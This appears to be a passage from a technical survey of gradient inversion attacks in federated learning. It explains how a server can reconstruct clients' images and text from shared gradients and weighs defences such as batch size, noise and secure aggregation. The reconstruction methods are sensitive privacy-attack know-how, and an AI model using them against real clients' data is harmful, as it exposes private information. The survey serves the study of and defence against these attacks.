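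The theorem does not support that conclusion because it assumes strong convexity, which means that the objective is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Even the one-weight model violates this assumption, since 2 and −2 match the gradient equally well. Any batch in which two different images share a label also violates it, because swapping the images gives a second lowest point. At best, the assumption can hold near a solution, when the attacker has already almost recovered the images.

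Under its assumptions, the result also gives only an upper bound on the attack's error, and a higher bound does not imply a larger error. A privacy guarantee would require a lower bound on the error.

Moreover, the left-hand side is the total error over the whole batch, which grows even when every image is recovered equally well. Suppose the typical pixel error is 10%. For one CIFAR image, the total error is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. For 64 images of the same quality it is about 44, eight times as much, although each picture is exactly as clear as before. To find the typical error per value, divide both sides by $\sqrt{BCHW}$ and write $e_0$ for the typical error at the start and $e$ for that at the end:

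$$e \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\mu + L}\right)^{I} e_0 + \frac{\sqrt{2(\mu + L)}}{\mu}\,\kappa .$$

The batch size no longer appears in the bound on the quality of an individual image, so the bound gets worse only if $\mu$, $L$ or $\kappa$ changes with the batch. The theorem does not specify how they change.

Even the square root in the original bound seems unnecessary. The proof treats the Euclidean length of a vector as the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which would make the length of (3, 4) equal to 7 instead of 5. It then uses the factor $\sqrt{BCHW}$ to convert back to the Euclidean length, which $\kappa$ already bounds. Without these two steps, $B$ would not appear in the second term. The evidence that larger batches hinder gradient matching comes from experiments.

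Zhang and colleagues bound the leakage itself from above, which is the direction a client needs. They define leakage as 1 minus the average reconstruction error, scaled so that the largest possible error is 1. With a probability of at least $1 - 1/B$,

$$\text{leakage} \le 1 - \frac{c_a\,\bar{\Delta}}{2D} + c'\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B)}{2B}} .$$

The distortion $\bar{\Delta}$ is how much a defence, such as added noise, changes the gradient of a batch on average. $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs, and $c_a$ relates differences between gradients to differences between inputs. The constant $c'$ limits how much the average error can change when one example in the batch is replaced.

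The square-root term shrinks as the batch grows, so the bound approaches the level that the distortion alone would give. For $c' = 1$, the term is about 0.33 at batch size 16 and 0.11 at 256. Leakage cannot exceed 1 by definition, so the bound is informative only when the distortion term is larger than the square-root term. If a client sends its exact gradient, the distortion is zero and the theorem guarantees no protection at any batch size.

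Zhang and colleagues write that the bound does not prove that actual leakage falls steadily with batch size, and that they have not shown that $c'$ stays constant as batches grow for the procedures they evaluated.

The experiments test batch size on five image datasets, from MNIST to Tiny-ImageNet, with networks from LeNet to ResNet-50. Four clients train for 30 rounds, making one pass over their data per round, and the attacker uses Geiping and colleagues' method. Each client adds a random perturbation of length at most 1/255 to its gradient to imitate the distortion in the theorem.

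This design makes it hard to isolate the effect of averaging. If the examples' gradients point in unrelated directions, the average of 64 is about one-eighth as long as a single gradient, so the same perturbation is about eight times larger relative to it. With a fixed dataset and a single pass, larger batches also mean fewer local steps, which tends to make an update easier to invert.

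## Recovering whole batches exactly from linear layers

Each neuron of a linear layer mixes the inputs in different proportions, so a wide layer gives the server hundreds or thousands of mixtures of the same few inputs. An honest-but-curious server can often work out the inputs from these mixtures, and in some cases it recovers every image or sentence in the batch exactly.

### The gradient as a product of two matrices

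Take a linear layer with $h$ neurons, inputs of $p$ values each and a batch of $B$ examples. Put the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and the error signals as the columns of a matrix $\Delta$ with one row per neuron. Each example contributes its error signals multiplied by its input, so the weight gradient of the whole batch is

$$G = \Delta X^{\top}.$$

The division by the batch size only rescales $\Delta$. The bias gradient is the sum of $\Delta$'s columns.

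The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rank of $G$ is at most $B$, because every row is a combination of the same $B$ inputs. With 20 CIFAR-10 images and 200 neurons, $G$ has 200 rows of 3,072 numbers, but its rank is at most 20. The rank normally equals $B$, so the server can also read the batch size from it.

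In a small example, the two inputs from the previous section each gain a third value, becoming (2, −1, 0) and (1, 3, 1), and pass through three neurons. The gradients below are sums, which the server gets by multiplying the averages by two.

| Neuron | Error signals for the two inputs | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 0.2 | (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.4 | (0.6, 1.1, 0.4) | 0.5 |
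| 3 | 0.4 and 0 | (0.8, −0.4, 0) | 0.4 |

The third row of the weight gradient matrix is 1.6 times the first minus 0.8 times the second, so the matrix has rank 2 even though the layer has three neurons.

However, the rank does not determine the inputs. The inputs (1.5, 1, 0.5) and (1, 3, 1) would produce the same weight and bias gradients as the real inputs if their error signals were 0.6 and −0.1 at the first neuron, 0.2 and 0.3 at the second, and 0.8 and −0.4 at the third. The first is a blend of the two real inputs.

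In general, a standard matrix decomposition gives the attacker some pair of factors, $G = LR$. If $\Delta$ and $X$ both have rank $B$, there is exactly one $B \times B$ matrix $Q$ that turns this pair into the true one:

$$\Delta = LQ, \qquad X^{\top} = Q^{-1}R .$$

The attacker only has to find $Q$, which has 400 entries for a batch of 20 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 61,440 unknown pixel values in gradient matching. The size of $Q$ does not depend on image resolution. To choose the right $Q$, the attacker needs more information about the inputs or the error signals.

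### Separating inputs by their statistics

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses a signal-processing method called independent component analysis. The method can separate the voices of speakers at a party when several microphones each record a different mixture of them. It works because a mixture of many independent signals tends to look more like a bell curve than the individual signals do.

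The attack searches for combinations of the gradient's rows whose values are as far from a bell curve as possible. It penalises combinations that resemble one another, because otherwise it would find the same image repeatedly. It also favours smooth images. The method cannot distinguish an image from its negative, so the attacker looks at both and picks the one that looks natural.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested their attack on a two-layer network with 256 neurons in the first layer, using 64 × 64 pixel images from Tiny-ImageNet. The average LPIPS, where lower means closer to the original image, was 0.082 for batches of 8, 0.217 for 64 and 0.388 for 256. Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching scored 0.182, 0.620 and 0.720. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the advantage shrank as batches grew, and at 256 the two attacks scored almost the same, 0.610 and 0.614. One likely reason is that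 a small image provides fewer values for estimating a distribution.

Only the batches of eight come close to the LPIPS limit of 0.1 that Du and colleagues set for a disclosed image, so this is approximate recovery, although of much larger batches than before. The statistical criterion that gives the method its name also contributed least. On batches of 32, removing it raised LPIPS from 0.081 to 0.092, while removing the smoothness term raised it to 0.368 and removing the penalty on similar combinations raised it to 0.546. (The study's main results list 0.164 for the complete attack at this batch size, so the baseline may come from a differently tuned run.)

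The attack requires at least as many neurons as examples and is sensitive to noise. When Kariyappa and colleagues scaled the gradient to length 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to each entry, LPIPS for batches of eight rose from 0.082 to 0.474. Gradient matching did slightly better under the same noise, at 0.426.

### Using the zeros that ReLU leaves

SPEAR, the attack by Dimitrov and colleagues, uses no knowledge of images. It relies on ReLU, which sets an example's error signal to zero at every neuron the example does not activate. At the start of training, about half the entries of $\Delta$ are zero for this reason. A wrong $Q$ mixes the columns of $\Delta$, and the mixtures contain few zeros because the columns have their zeros in different places. In the small case, only the true error signals include a zero.

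With two examples, that zero reveals the first input, because dividing the third neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives (2, −1, 0). In a batch of 20, however, only about one neuron in 50,000 is active for exactly one example. Neurons that are inactive for a particular example are much easier to find, because they make up about half of the total.

The attacker picks $B - 1$ neurons at random and computes a linear combination $v$ of the gradient's rows that is perpendicular to the chosen neurons' rows. It then takes the dot product of $v$ with all the other rows. If the chosen neurons were all inactive for the same example, $v$ is perpendicular to all the other inputs in the batch, so the products are that example's error signals, up to a common factor, and about half of them are zero. Otherwise, usually only the chosen neurons give zero, and the attacker discards $v$.

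In the small case, $B - 1$ is 1. Choosing the third neuron gives $v$ = (7, 14, 5), whose products with the three rows are 10.8, 21.6 and 0. These are 54 times the second example's error signals, 0.2, 0.4 and 0. Once the attacker has such a list for every example, they can use the bias gradient to find the unknown factors, then invert $Q$ to recover the inputs.

The attacker can also check the result without seeing the original inputs. It feeds the recovered inputs through the layer and compares the neurons they activate with those that have nonzero error signals. For the correct batch, the two normally match exactly.

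Dimitrov and colleagues tested their attack, SPEAR, on 100 batches of 20 images from each of several datasets, using a six-layer network of linear layers with 200 neurons each. They recovered 99% of the batches up to rounding errors, in less than three minutes per batch. The recovered images included ImageNet pictures of 720 × 720 pixels, with an average PSNR of 125.6 dB. At 120 dB, the typical pixel error is a millionth of the range from black to white. On ImageNet pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, Geiping and colleagues' attack took 18 minutes per batch and reached 19.6 dB, even though it was given the labels and SPEAR was not.

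Repeated labels did not protect against SPEAR, although they made gradient matching harder in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. When all 20 images came from one class, SPEAR still recovered 98% of the batches. It also works on tables of personal data, and with 16 records from a census dataset, it recovered every categorical entry correctly.

The method's weakness is the number of guesses it needs, which roughly doubles with each example added to the batch. The chance that $B - 1$ random neurons are all inactive for the same example is about $B/2^{B-1}$, or 1 in 2,048 for a batch of 16, and finding all 16 examples takes about 180,000 guesses. Dimitrov and colleagues stopped after two billion guesses. With 200 neurons per layer, the share of batches they recovered fell from 99% at batch size 20 to 63% at 24. With 2,000 neurons per layer, they recovered every batch at these sizes with about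 a twentieth of the guesses.

An attacker can guess better by starting from a rough reconstruction. Dimitrov and colleagues first ran gradient matching, used the blurred images to estimate which neurons were inactive for each example, and drew their guesses from those neurons. They tested ten batches per setting and recovered all ten batches of 50 examples with 400 neurons, and six of the ten batches of 100 examples with 2,000 neurons. In the other four, they still found more than 97 of the 100 examples' directions.

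### Replacing guesses with a search

*SPEAR++* (2025) removes most of the guessing by using sparse dictionary learning, a known problem of finding lists with many zeros in a set of mixtures, for which efficient methods exist. The attack minimises the sum of the absolute values in $Lq$, where $q$ is a candidate column of $Q$ with a fixed length of 1. $L$ preserves lengths here, so $Lq$ also has length 1, and lists of that length with many zeros have small sums. The attack uses this sum because a count of zeros can't guide a search, since it stays the same until an entry becomes exactly zero.

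The attack runs this search from a million random starting points, taking 500 steps from each, and then selects among the results as SPEAR does. Its running time grows polynomially with the batch size instead of doubling with each additional example. In the CIFAR-10 results below, a batch counts as recovered if its average PSNR exceeds 90 dB.

| Neurons per layer | Batch size | Batches recovered | Average PSNR (dB) |
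|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% | 121.0 |
| 200 | 25 | 77% | 96.0 |
| 200 | 30 | 25% | 41.7 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% | 125.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% | 69.3 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% | 10.4 |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% | 120.9 |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% | 45.3 |

A different optimiser raised the last result to 77%, so part of that failure lay in the search and not in the gradient.

Recovery depends on the batch size relative to the width of the layer. With a batch of 150, the attack recovers nothing from a layer of 1,000 neurons but every example from a layer of 4,000. For recovery to stay near-certain, width has to grow somewhat faster than the batch. It took 10 neurons per example in the narrowest network tested and about 27 in the widest, though the tested sizes are too far apart to place the limits precisely. A modest change in batch size or width can move a client from no visible leakage to perfect copies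 of its data, whereas gradient matching gets gradually worse as batches grow.

### Combining constraints from several layers

Both of these attacks need ReLU's zeros and work on one layer at a time. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) describes an attack that works without the zeros and uses all the linear layers together. The attack divides each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. For two examples, the results lie on the line through the inputs, as in the previous section. For $B$ examples, they lie in a flat space of at most $B - 1$ dimensions, which the attacker can compute if at least $B$ neurons have nonzero bias gradients.

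The attack is still gradient matching, but it adds a penalty when the dummy images produce inputs to a linear layer that lie outside that layer's flat space. A stricter version keeps the dummy images inside the first layer's space by building them from points in it. A third version, which Bouros and Liavas call linear, skips the division and only requires the inputs to be linear combinations of the gradient's rows.

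The tests used Tiny-ImageNet and networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The activation function was either ReLU or Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. The table gives the average LPIPS for the penalty version.

| Activation | Attack | Batch of 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | Gradient matching alone | 0.115 | 0.329 | 0.406 | 0.556 |
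| Leaky ReLU | Cocktail Party Attack | 0.156 | 0.229 | 0.274 | 0.394 |
| Leaky ReLU | With subspace penalty | 0.054 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.331 |
| ReLU | Gradient matching alone | 0.469 | 0.703 | 0.726 | 0.739 |
| ReLU | Cocktail Party Attack | 0.156 | 0.230 | 0.275 | 0.387 |
| ReLU | With subspace penalty | 0.186 | 0.563 | 0.664 | 0.685 |

With Leaky ReLU, the average stays below 0.1 up to a batch of 128. With ReLU, the attack fails on larger batches because at most ten neurons in the second layer are active, too few to determine a space for even 16 examples. Zeros therefore help SPEAR only while enough neurons remain active, and a network without zeros is not safe either.

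These reconstructions are again approximate, and the results are averaged over five batches per setting. Each attack ran for 25,000 iterations, and the subspace attacks did so from two starting points. They sometimes returned the same image twice and missed another.

Hiding the batch size does not help the client. On CIFAR-10 with ReLU, LPIPS improved from 0.161 to 0.034 when the attacker assumed 32 images instead of the true 16, because duplicate reconstructions went into the extra slots. It worsened to 0.236 when the attacker assumed 12. The 0.034 score covers only the best 16 of the 32 reconstructions, so the attacker has to recognise and discard the rest, which is usually easy with pictures.

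### Narrow layers, dependent examples and noise

If a layer has fewer neurons than the batch has examples, it does not provide enough mixtures to separate the examples. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues gives the same limit when applied to the first layer alone. With $h$ neurons and $p$ input values, that layer has $h(p+1)$ parameters, so when it has fewer neurons than input values, a batch of $h + 1$ or more examples can change without changing the layer's gradient. The gradients of other layers may still help the attacker.

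Many image networks have only one linear layer, the last, with one neuron per class. Its error signals sum to zero for each example, so with ten classes the layer's gradient has rank at most nine. The server therefore cannot separate a batch of 32 examples from this gradient by factorisation alone, however it searches for $Q$.

The rank of $G$ can also fall below the batch size in a wide layer. If two examples have proportional error signals at every neuron, $G$ contains only a fixed combination of their inputs, which no choice of $Q$ can separate. An example that the model already fits perfectly has no error signals, so it contributes nothing to $G$. A client can't count on either case, since Dimitrov and colleagues found that in small test cases SPEAR was usually limited by the number of guesses rather than by missing information.

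Secure aggregation enlarges the effective batch, so Dimitrov and colleagues recommend combining updates from many clients. Recovery then depends on how the clients' total number of examples compares with the width of the layer. Five clients with 30 images each amount to a batch of 150, which SPEAR++ recovers from a layer of 4,000 neurons.

Adding noise to gradients makes recovery approximate instead of exact, but small amounts are not enough to protect the data. When Dimitrov and colleagues added noise about as large as the median entry of the attacked layer's gradient, SPEAR still reached about 29 dB on batches of 20, similar to what gradient matching achieved without noise. *SPEAR++* reports an average of 55 dB for batches of 150, though with noise only about a tenth as large as a typical gradient entry.

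Clipping, which limits the length of each example's gradient and usually accompanies such noise, offers no protection on its own because it multiplies all of an example's error signals by the same number and leaves the inputs in the product unchanged.

Noise that stops one attack can still be far too weak to give a meaningful formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect what the server sees, and a smaller value of its parameter $\varepsilon$ means a stricter limit. The noise that stopped the Cocktail Party Attack corresponded to an $\varepsilon$ of 6,056, which guarantees almost no privacy.

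### Features instead of pixels

In a convolutional network, the first linear layer receives features extracted by earlier layers, so all these attacks recover features rather than images. A malicious server can avoid this by inserting a linear layer at the front of the network. An honest-but-curious server has to search for an image that would produce the recovered features.

Kariyappa and colleagues tried this on VGG-16, an image network whose first linear layer has 4,096 neurons, with ImageNet batches of up to 1,024. They recovered most of the features almost perfectly. The reconstructed images were much less accurate, with an LPIPS of 0.483 at batch size 32 and 0.509 at 1,024. Gradient matching alone did worse, scoring 0.536 at 32 and 0.652 at 256. At larger batch sizes, it ran out of memory on eight GPUs.

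Batch size hardly affected the result, and most of the image quality was lost in turning features back into pictures. More accurate features improved the pictures only a little. With batches of 16, SPEAR raised the average cosine similarity between recovered and true features from 0.939 to 0.984, but LPIPS improved only from 0.388 to 0.362 with gradient matching added to both attacks. Even without a good picture, an attacker can use the features to infer attributes of the person or object shown.

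Labels matter more for the subspace attack than for the Cocktail Party Attack, which does not use them. With VGG-16 and batches of 256, the strict linear version by Bouros and Liavas recovered features with a cosine similarity of 0.614 without the labels and 0.957 with them. The Cocktail Party Attack scored 0.919 in both cases.

Exact recovery is sometimes possible through convolutional layers too. In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) obtain the features of a single example by division, then work backwards layer by layer to the pixels. At each convolutional layer, they solve linear equations for the layer's input, formed from its weight gradient and the known error signals. They also propose an algorithm for small batches. The method needs enough equations at each layer, so the size and spacing of the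 convolutions affect how much it can recover.

### Testing text one token at a time

The mixing is simpler to undo for text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table that the server also has. The attacker can therefore test whether each entry in the table is consistent with the gradient, without needing to find $Q$.

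*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to transformers, the usual architecture of language models. A transformer's first attention layer begins by passing every token's vector through linear layers. If the batch contains fewer tokens than the vector has entries, the gradient's mixtures span only part of the space. The client's token vectors lie in that part, and a random vector almost certainly does not. The attacker measures how far each candidate vector is from that part and keeps the candidates whose distance is nearly zero.

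This gives a set of tokens for each position but not the sentences. In left-to-right models such as GPT-2, the input to the second attention layer at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker can therefore build each sentence one token at a time, running the same test for each candidate on the second layer's gradient. For 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total, the first test cut about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones.

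The table shows how many of the original words the attack recovered, as a ROUGE-1 score out of 100. CoLA contains short example sentences, and Rotten Tomatoes contains longer sentences from film reviews.

| Model | Vector length | Text | Batch of 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
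| LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The limit depends on the number of tokens, not sentences. Sixty-four sentences averaging 12 tokens already fill GPT-2's 768 dimensions, after which every candidate passes the test. Larger models have longer vectors, so an attacker can recover larger batches from them, though recovering a batch of 128 from LLaMa-2 took more than two hours. Putting the same text into fewer, longer examples doesn't protect it. Petrov and colleagues recovered a single 512-token passage perfectly from GPT-2.

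BERT resists this attack better because each token attends to the tokens both before and after it. Every input to its second attention layer therefore depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences, and Petrov and colleagues capped the search at ten million. On Rotten Tomatoes, the score fell from 98.1 for batches of two sentences to 66.8 for four and 37.1 for eight.

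In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked larger batches on BERT with Grab, an approximate method that alternates between gradient matching, which finds the tokens, and a search that puts them in order. The attack remained highly effective in tests with batches of up to 128. Its best recovery rate, 92.9%, comes from the benchmark comparison with earlier attacks, so it should not be read as the rate for batches of 64 to 128.

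Grab also works with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during each training step to prevent overfitting. The server has no record of which neurons the client switched off, so Grab estimates them along with the text. With dropout active and the token table frozen, it recovered up to 48.5 percentage points more than the best earlier attack.

Wang and Li, in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that the code of earlier matching attacks computed the client's gradient with dropout switched off, which does not happen in normal training. With dropout on, LAMP, the strongest of those attacks, recovered much less, and they concluded that such attacks pose minimal threats to large language models. However, LAMP does not estimate which neurons dropout removed, and Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can. Dropout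 should also hinder DAGER in models that apply it to the token vectors before the first attention layer, because the altered vectors no longer match the table.

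## Image resolution

A colour image has three values per pixel, so doubling its height and width quadruples the number of values an attacker has to find. A 32 × 32 image has 3,072 values and a 224 × 224 image has 150,528. The gradient usually stays the same length, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights across an image of any size. ResNet-18 with an output layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes has about 11.7 million parameters at either resolution.

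### Counting unknowns against gradient entries

A simple way to judge whether an attack can succeed is to count each gradient entry as an equation and each pixel value as an unknown. With ResNet-18, there are about 3,800 equations per unknown for the small image and 78 for the large one. A single image would have to be about 1,975 pixels on each side before its unknowns outnumbered the equations.

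Du and colleagues state a theorem about what happens beyond that point. Let $\Phi$ be the function that turns a batch of $B$ images with $D$ values each into a gradient with $p$ entries. If $p < BD$, according to the theorem, there is at least one change $\Delta$ to the private batch $x$ for which

$$\Phi(x + \Delta) = \Phi(x).$$

An attacker who matched the gradient perfectly could then still end up with the wrong images.

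The proof does not establish this for every batch. Like the derivation by Zhang and colleagues, it relies on there being directions in which a small change to such a batch has no first-order effect on the gradient, but curvature can still change the gradient. The proof also assumes that $\Delta$ is a multiple of $x$, although nothing guarantees that $x$ points in one of those directions.

A gradient can sometimes determine the private values uniquely even when there are fewer equations than unknowns. In the one-weight model with a batch of two, the gradient is the average of the two squared private values. This gives one equation for two unknowns, but the gradient is 0 only if both values are 0.

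If the gradient varies continuously with the input and has fewer entries than the input has values, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology guarantees that at least two different inputs produce the same gradient. It does not guarantee that a particular client's photograph is one of them. Proving that requires extra conditions, such as the smoothness and constant rank that Zhang and colleagues assume.

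An image can still be exposed when the gradient gives fewer equations than the image has pixel values, because natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Most of the other images that produce the same gradient may look like noise, and an attacker with a prior can discard them. The attacker also may not need every pixel. A photograph of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels has more values than ResNet-18 has parameters, but a 224 × 224 copy would still show who is in it and has only about an eighty-fourth as many values. Guo and colleagues' ROG attack uses this by searching for a lower-resolution version of the image.

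A surplus of equations does not guarantee recovery, because many of them may be redundant.

### Independent equations in convolutional layers

In a linear layer, each entry of a single example's weight gradient is one error signal multiplied by one input value. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at every position in the picture, so the corresponding entry is a sum:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_a} = \sum_s \delta_s\,x_{s+a},$$

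where $s$ runs over the positions of the filter and $a$ is the weight's place within it. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time visits 900 positions in a 32-pixel image and 49,284 in a 224-pixel image. The parts of a large image therefore mix with one another in the gradient, much as the examples in a batch do.

*Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) measures how much information this leaves. The attack works backwards from the network's output and, at each convolutional layer, combines two sets of linear equations for the layer's input. In the first set, applying the filters to the input must give the outputs that the attacker has already reconstructed. In the second, the input must give the observed weight gradient. Chen and Campbell compare the rank of the combined system, which is the number of independent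 equations, with the number of unknowns.

One network begins with six 4 × 4 filters that move two pixels at a time. On a CIFAR-10 image, this layer has 1,350 outputs and 288 weights, which give 1,638 equations for 3,072 unknown pixel values. Only 1,602 of the equations are independent, 1,470 fewer than a unique solution requires. The other 36 are redundant because six filters form 36 ordered pairs, including each filter paired with itself. For each pair, multiplying one filter's gradient by the other's weights, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a combination of the outputs.

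On a 224-pixel image, the same layer would have 73,926 outputs but still only 288 weights. Its gradient would add at most 252 independent equations to those from the outputs, and the attacker would have to solve for 150,528 unknown pixel values. The attacker would depend almost entirely on the outputs, which they would know only as accurately as they had reconstructed the later layers.

Chen and Campbell combine the shortages into one number for a network $\mathcal{M}$ with $d$ convolutional layers:

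$$c(\mathcal{M}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{d - i + 1}{d}\,\bigl(\mathrm{rank}(u_i) - n_i\bigr),$$

where $u_i$ is the system of equations at layer $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of unknowns. Shortages near the input count more, because later layers cannot restore what the first one has lost. The highest possible value is 0, which should mean the least privacy. The table compares this number with the error of the reconstructions, averaged over two CIFAR-10 images per network. The networks had random weights, and the attacker had the gradient of a single image.

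| Missing equations, by convolutional layer | $c(\mathcal{M})$ | MSE from equations alone | MSE with gradient matching added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.0008 |
| 1,470 | −1,470 | 0.0346 | 0.0051 |
| 0; 0 | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.0020 |
| 1,470; 1,050 | −1,995 | 0.0518 | 0.0322 |
| 2,146; 0 | −2,146 | 0.0429 | 0.0417 |
| 0; 4,533 | −2,266 | 0.0531 | 0.0478 |
| 0; 3,965; 386 | −2,772 | 0.0547 | 0.0610 |
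| 0; 9,316; 0 | −6,211 | 0.0406 | 0.0139 |

When no equations were missing, solving them recovered the image almost perfectly. The last network is an exception to the general trend because it has by far the lowest $c(\mathcal{M})$ but leaked more than most of the others. Its second layer has only 3,228 independent equations for 12,544 input values, but those values all come from 3,072 pixel values, so there may be enough equations. Counting layer by layer does not account for this. Chen and Campbell acknowledge that the relation is not strictly monotonic, and they did not vary the resolution.

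### Experiments with larger images

Wei and colleagues reconstructed LFW faces at 32 × 32, 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels, and a chest X-ray at 512 × 512. They presented this as a correction to Zhu and colleagues, whose attack had failed above 64 × 64. At all three face sizes, starting the search from a repeated tile took a quarter to a third as many iterations as starting from random noise.

In this test, Wei and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in every convolutional layer to handle larger images, a change they expected to make the model overfit more. Doubling the filters in two successive layers quadruples the weights between them, just as doubling an image's sides quadruples its pixel values. The test therefore shows that larger images can leak from larger networks, but not how resolution affects leakage from a fixed network. The X-ray is a single example without a score, and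 X-rays are probably easier to reconstruct than their size suggests because they are grey and mostly smooth.

Du and colleagues kept the network fixed and attacked single images of 32 to 512 pixels a side. They conclude that attacks work well on images smaller than 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30, but poorly on larger images. They tested the two limits separately, varying batch size only at 32 pixels. A batch of 25 images at 60 pixels, for example, falls within both limits but was not tested.

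The position of the limit is also uncertain because the dataset changes between 64 and 128 pixels. CIFAR-10 images have only 32 × 32 pixels, so the 64-pixel versions are enlargements with no extra detail. The attack that searches through an image generator also used a different generator for each dataset. It did better than the other attacks on large images, which Du and colleagues attribute to its smaller search space and the information about realistic images built into its generator.

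Their criterion for a successful attack may also be harder for large images to meet. At every resolution, they count an image as disclosed only if its LPIPS is below 0.1. In batches of 64, Guo and colleagues obtained nearly the same PSNR on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the LPIPS was 0.211 on the small CIFAR-10 images and 0.720 on the large ImageNet images. The datasets differ in more than image size, but the gap suggests that a threshold chosen for small images does not suit large ones.

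The loss of quality at higher resolution is clearer for single images. Guo and colleagues reached an SSIM of 0.741 and an LPIPS of 0.056 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.398 and 0.593 on ImageNet at 224 pixels. They used a much weaker smoothness prior on ImageNet, which may explain some of the difference.

A better-controlled test resized ImageNet pictures to several resolutions. Doubling the resolution reduced reconstruction quality more than doubling the batch size did, and Guo and colleagues conclude that resolution has more influence. But doubling both sides of an image quadruples the number of unknown pixel values, while doubling the batch size only doubles it. A fairer comparison would compare doubling the sides with quadrupling the batch size.

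They found a similar pattern when clients fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer with LoRA. The attacker adjusted the weights of an image generator, penalising rough images and mismatched patch edges. On single CIFAR-10 images, the attack reached a PSNR of 13.96 dB, an SSIM of 0.519 and an LPIPS of 0.080. A uniform grey picture might achieve the same PSNR, but the other two scores show that the attack recovered some structure. With batches of 64, the scores worsened to 12.06 dB, 0.381 and 0.143. On ImageNet, the attack failed at high resolution.

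LoRA's shorter gradient does not explain that failure by itself. The LoRA gradient that Badiya and colleagues attacked still had 23 times as many entries as a 224-pixel image has values. Their attack also recovered single CIFAR-10 images far more accurately than the attack by Guo and colleagues, although it relied on a change to the model. The results of Guo and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to what a stronger attack could recover from LoRA gradients.

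### How attackers recovered 224-pixel images

*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels from batches of 8 to 48 images. Its attack, GradInversion, targeted a pretrained ResNet-50. The attack first infers the labels from the last layer, assuming that no two images share a label, and then runs gradient matching with two additions.

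The first is a penalty on dummy images whose internal activations have the wrong batch normalisation statistics:

$$R_{\mathrm{BN}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_l \left\| \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l \right\|_2 + \sum_l \left\| \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^2 \right\|_2 .$$

Here $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ are the means and variances that the dummy batch produces at layer $l$, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the target values. For ResNet-50, the targets contain about 53,000 numbers, compared with roughly 25 million in the gradient. The targets help because they constrain every level of the network, from edges and textures to whole objects.

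The second addition corrects the position of objects. Convolutional networks respond in much the same way wherever an object appears, so searches from different random starts reconstruct the right object in slightly different places. GradInversion runs several searches together, aligns and averages their images, and penalises each search for the difference between its image and the average. On batches of eight, LPIPS was 0.919 with gradient matching alone, 0.655 with the image priors added, and 0.484 with the aligned average as well.

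Another measure used by Yin and colleagues shows the effect on privacy more clearly. For each reconstruction, they used a network's features to find the most similar original in the dataset, then checked whether it was the image that had been reconstructed. The match was correct for about 28% of the images even at batch size 48. The share nearly doubled for images chosen because they had the largest gradients in their class.

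*High-Fidelity Gradient Inversion in Distributed Learning* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2024) improved on these results without running several searches. Its attack starts with the easier problem of matching only the gradients of the deepest layers, then gradually adds those of earlier layers. It introduces the smoothness prior after 3,000 of its 15,000 steps and the batch normalisation prior after 5,000, so that it finds the content before refining the image. At each step it also ignores a random selection of gradient entries, which reduces the displacement of objects. Unlike GradInversion's label inference, its method can handle repeated labels.

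The table gives both studies' results for batches of eight ImageNet pictures with different labels.

| Study and network | Attack | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues | 10.25 | 1.319 |
| | Geiping and colleagues | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| | GradInversion, statistics stored in the model | 11.24 | 0.633 |
| | GradInversion, statistics of the private batch | 12.93 | 0.484 |
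| Ye and colleagues, ResNet-34 | Zhu and colleagues | 9.31 | 1.01 |
| | Geiping and colleagues | 11.99 | 0.58 |
| | GradInversion | 13.22 | 0.39 |
| | Stepwise attack | 15.12 | 0.33 |

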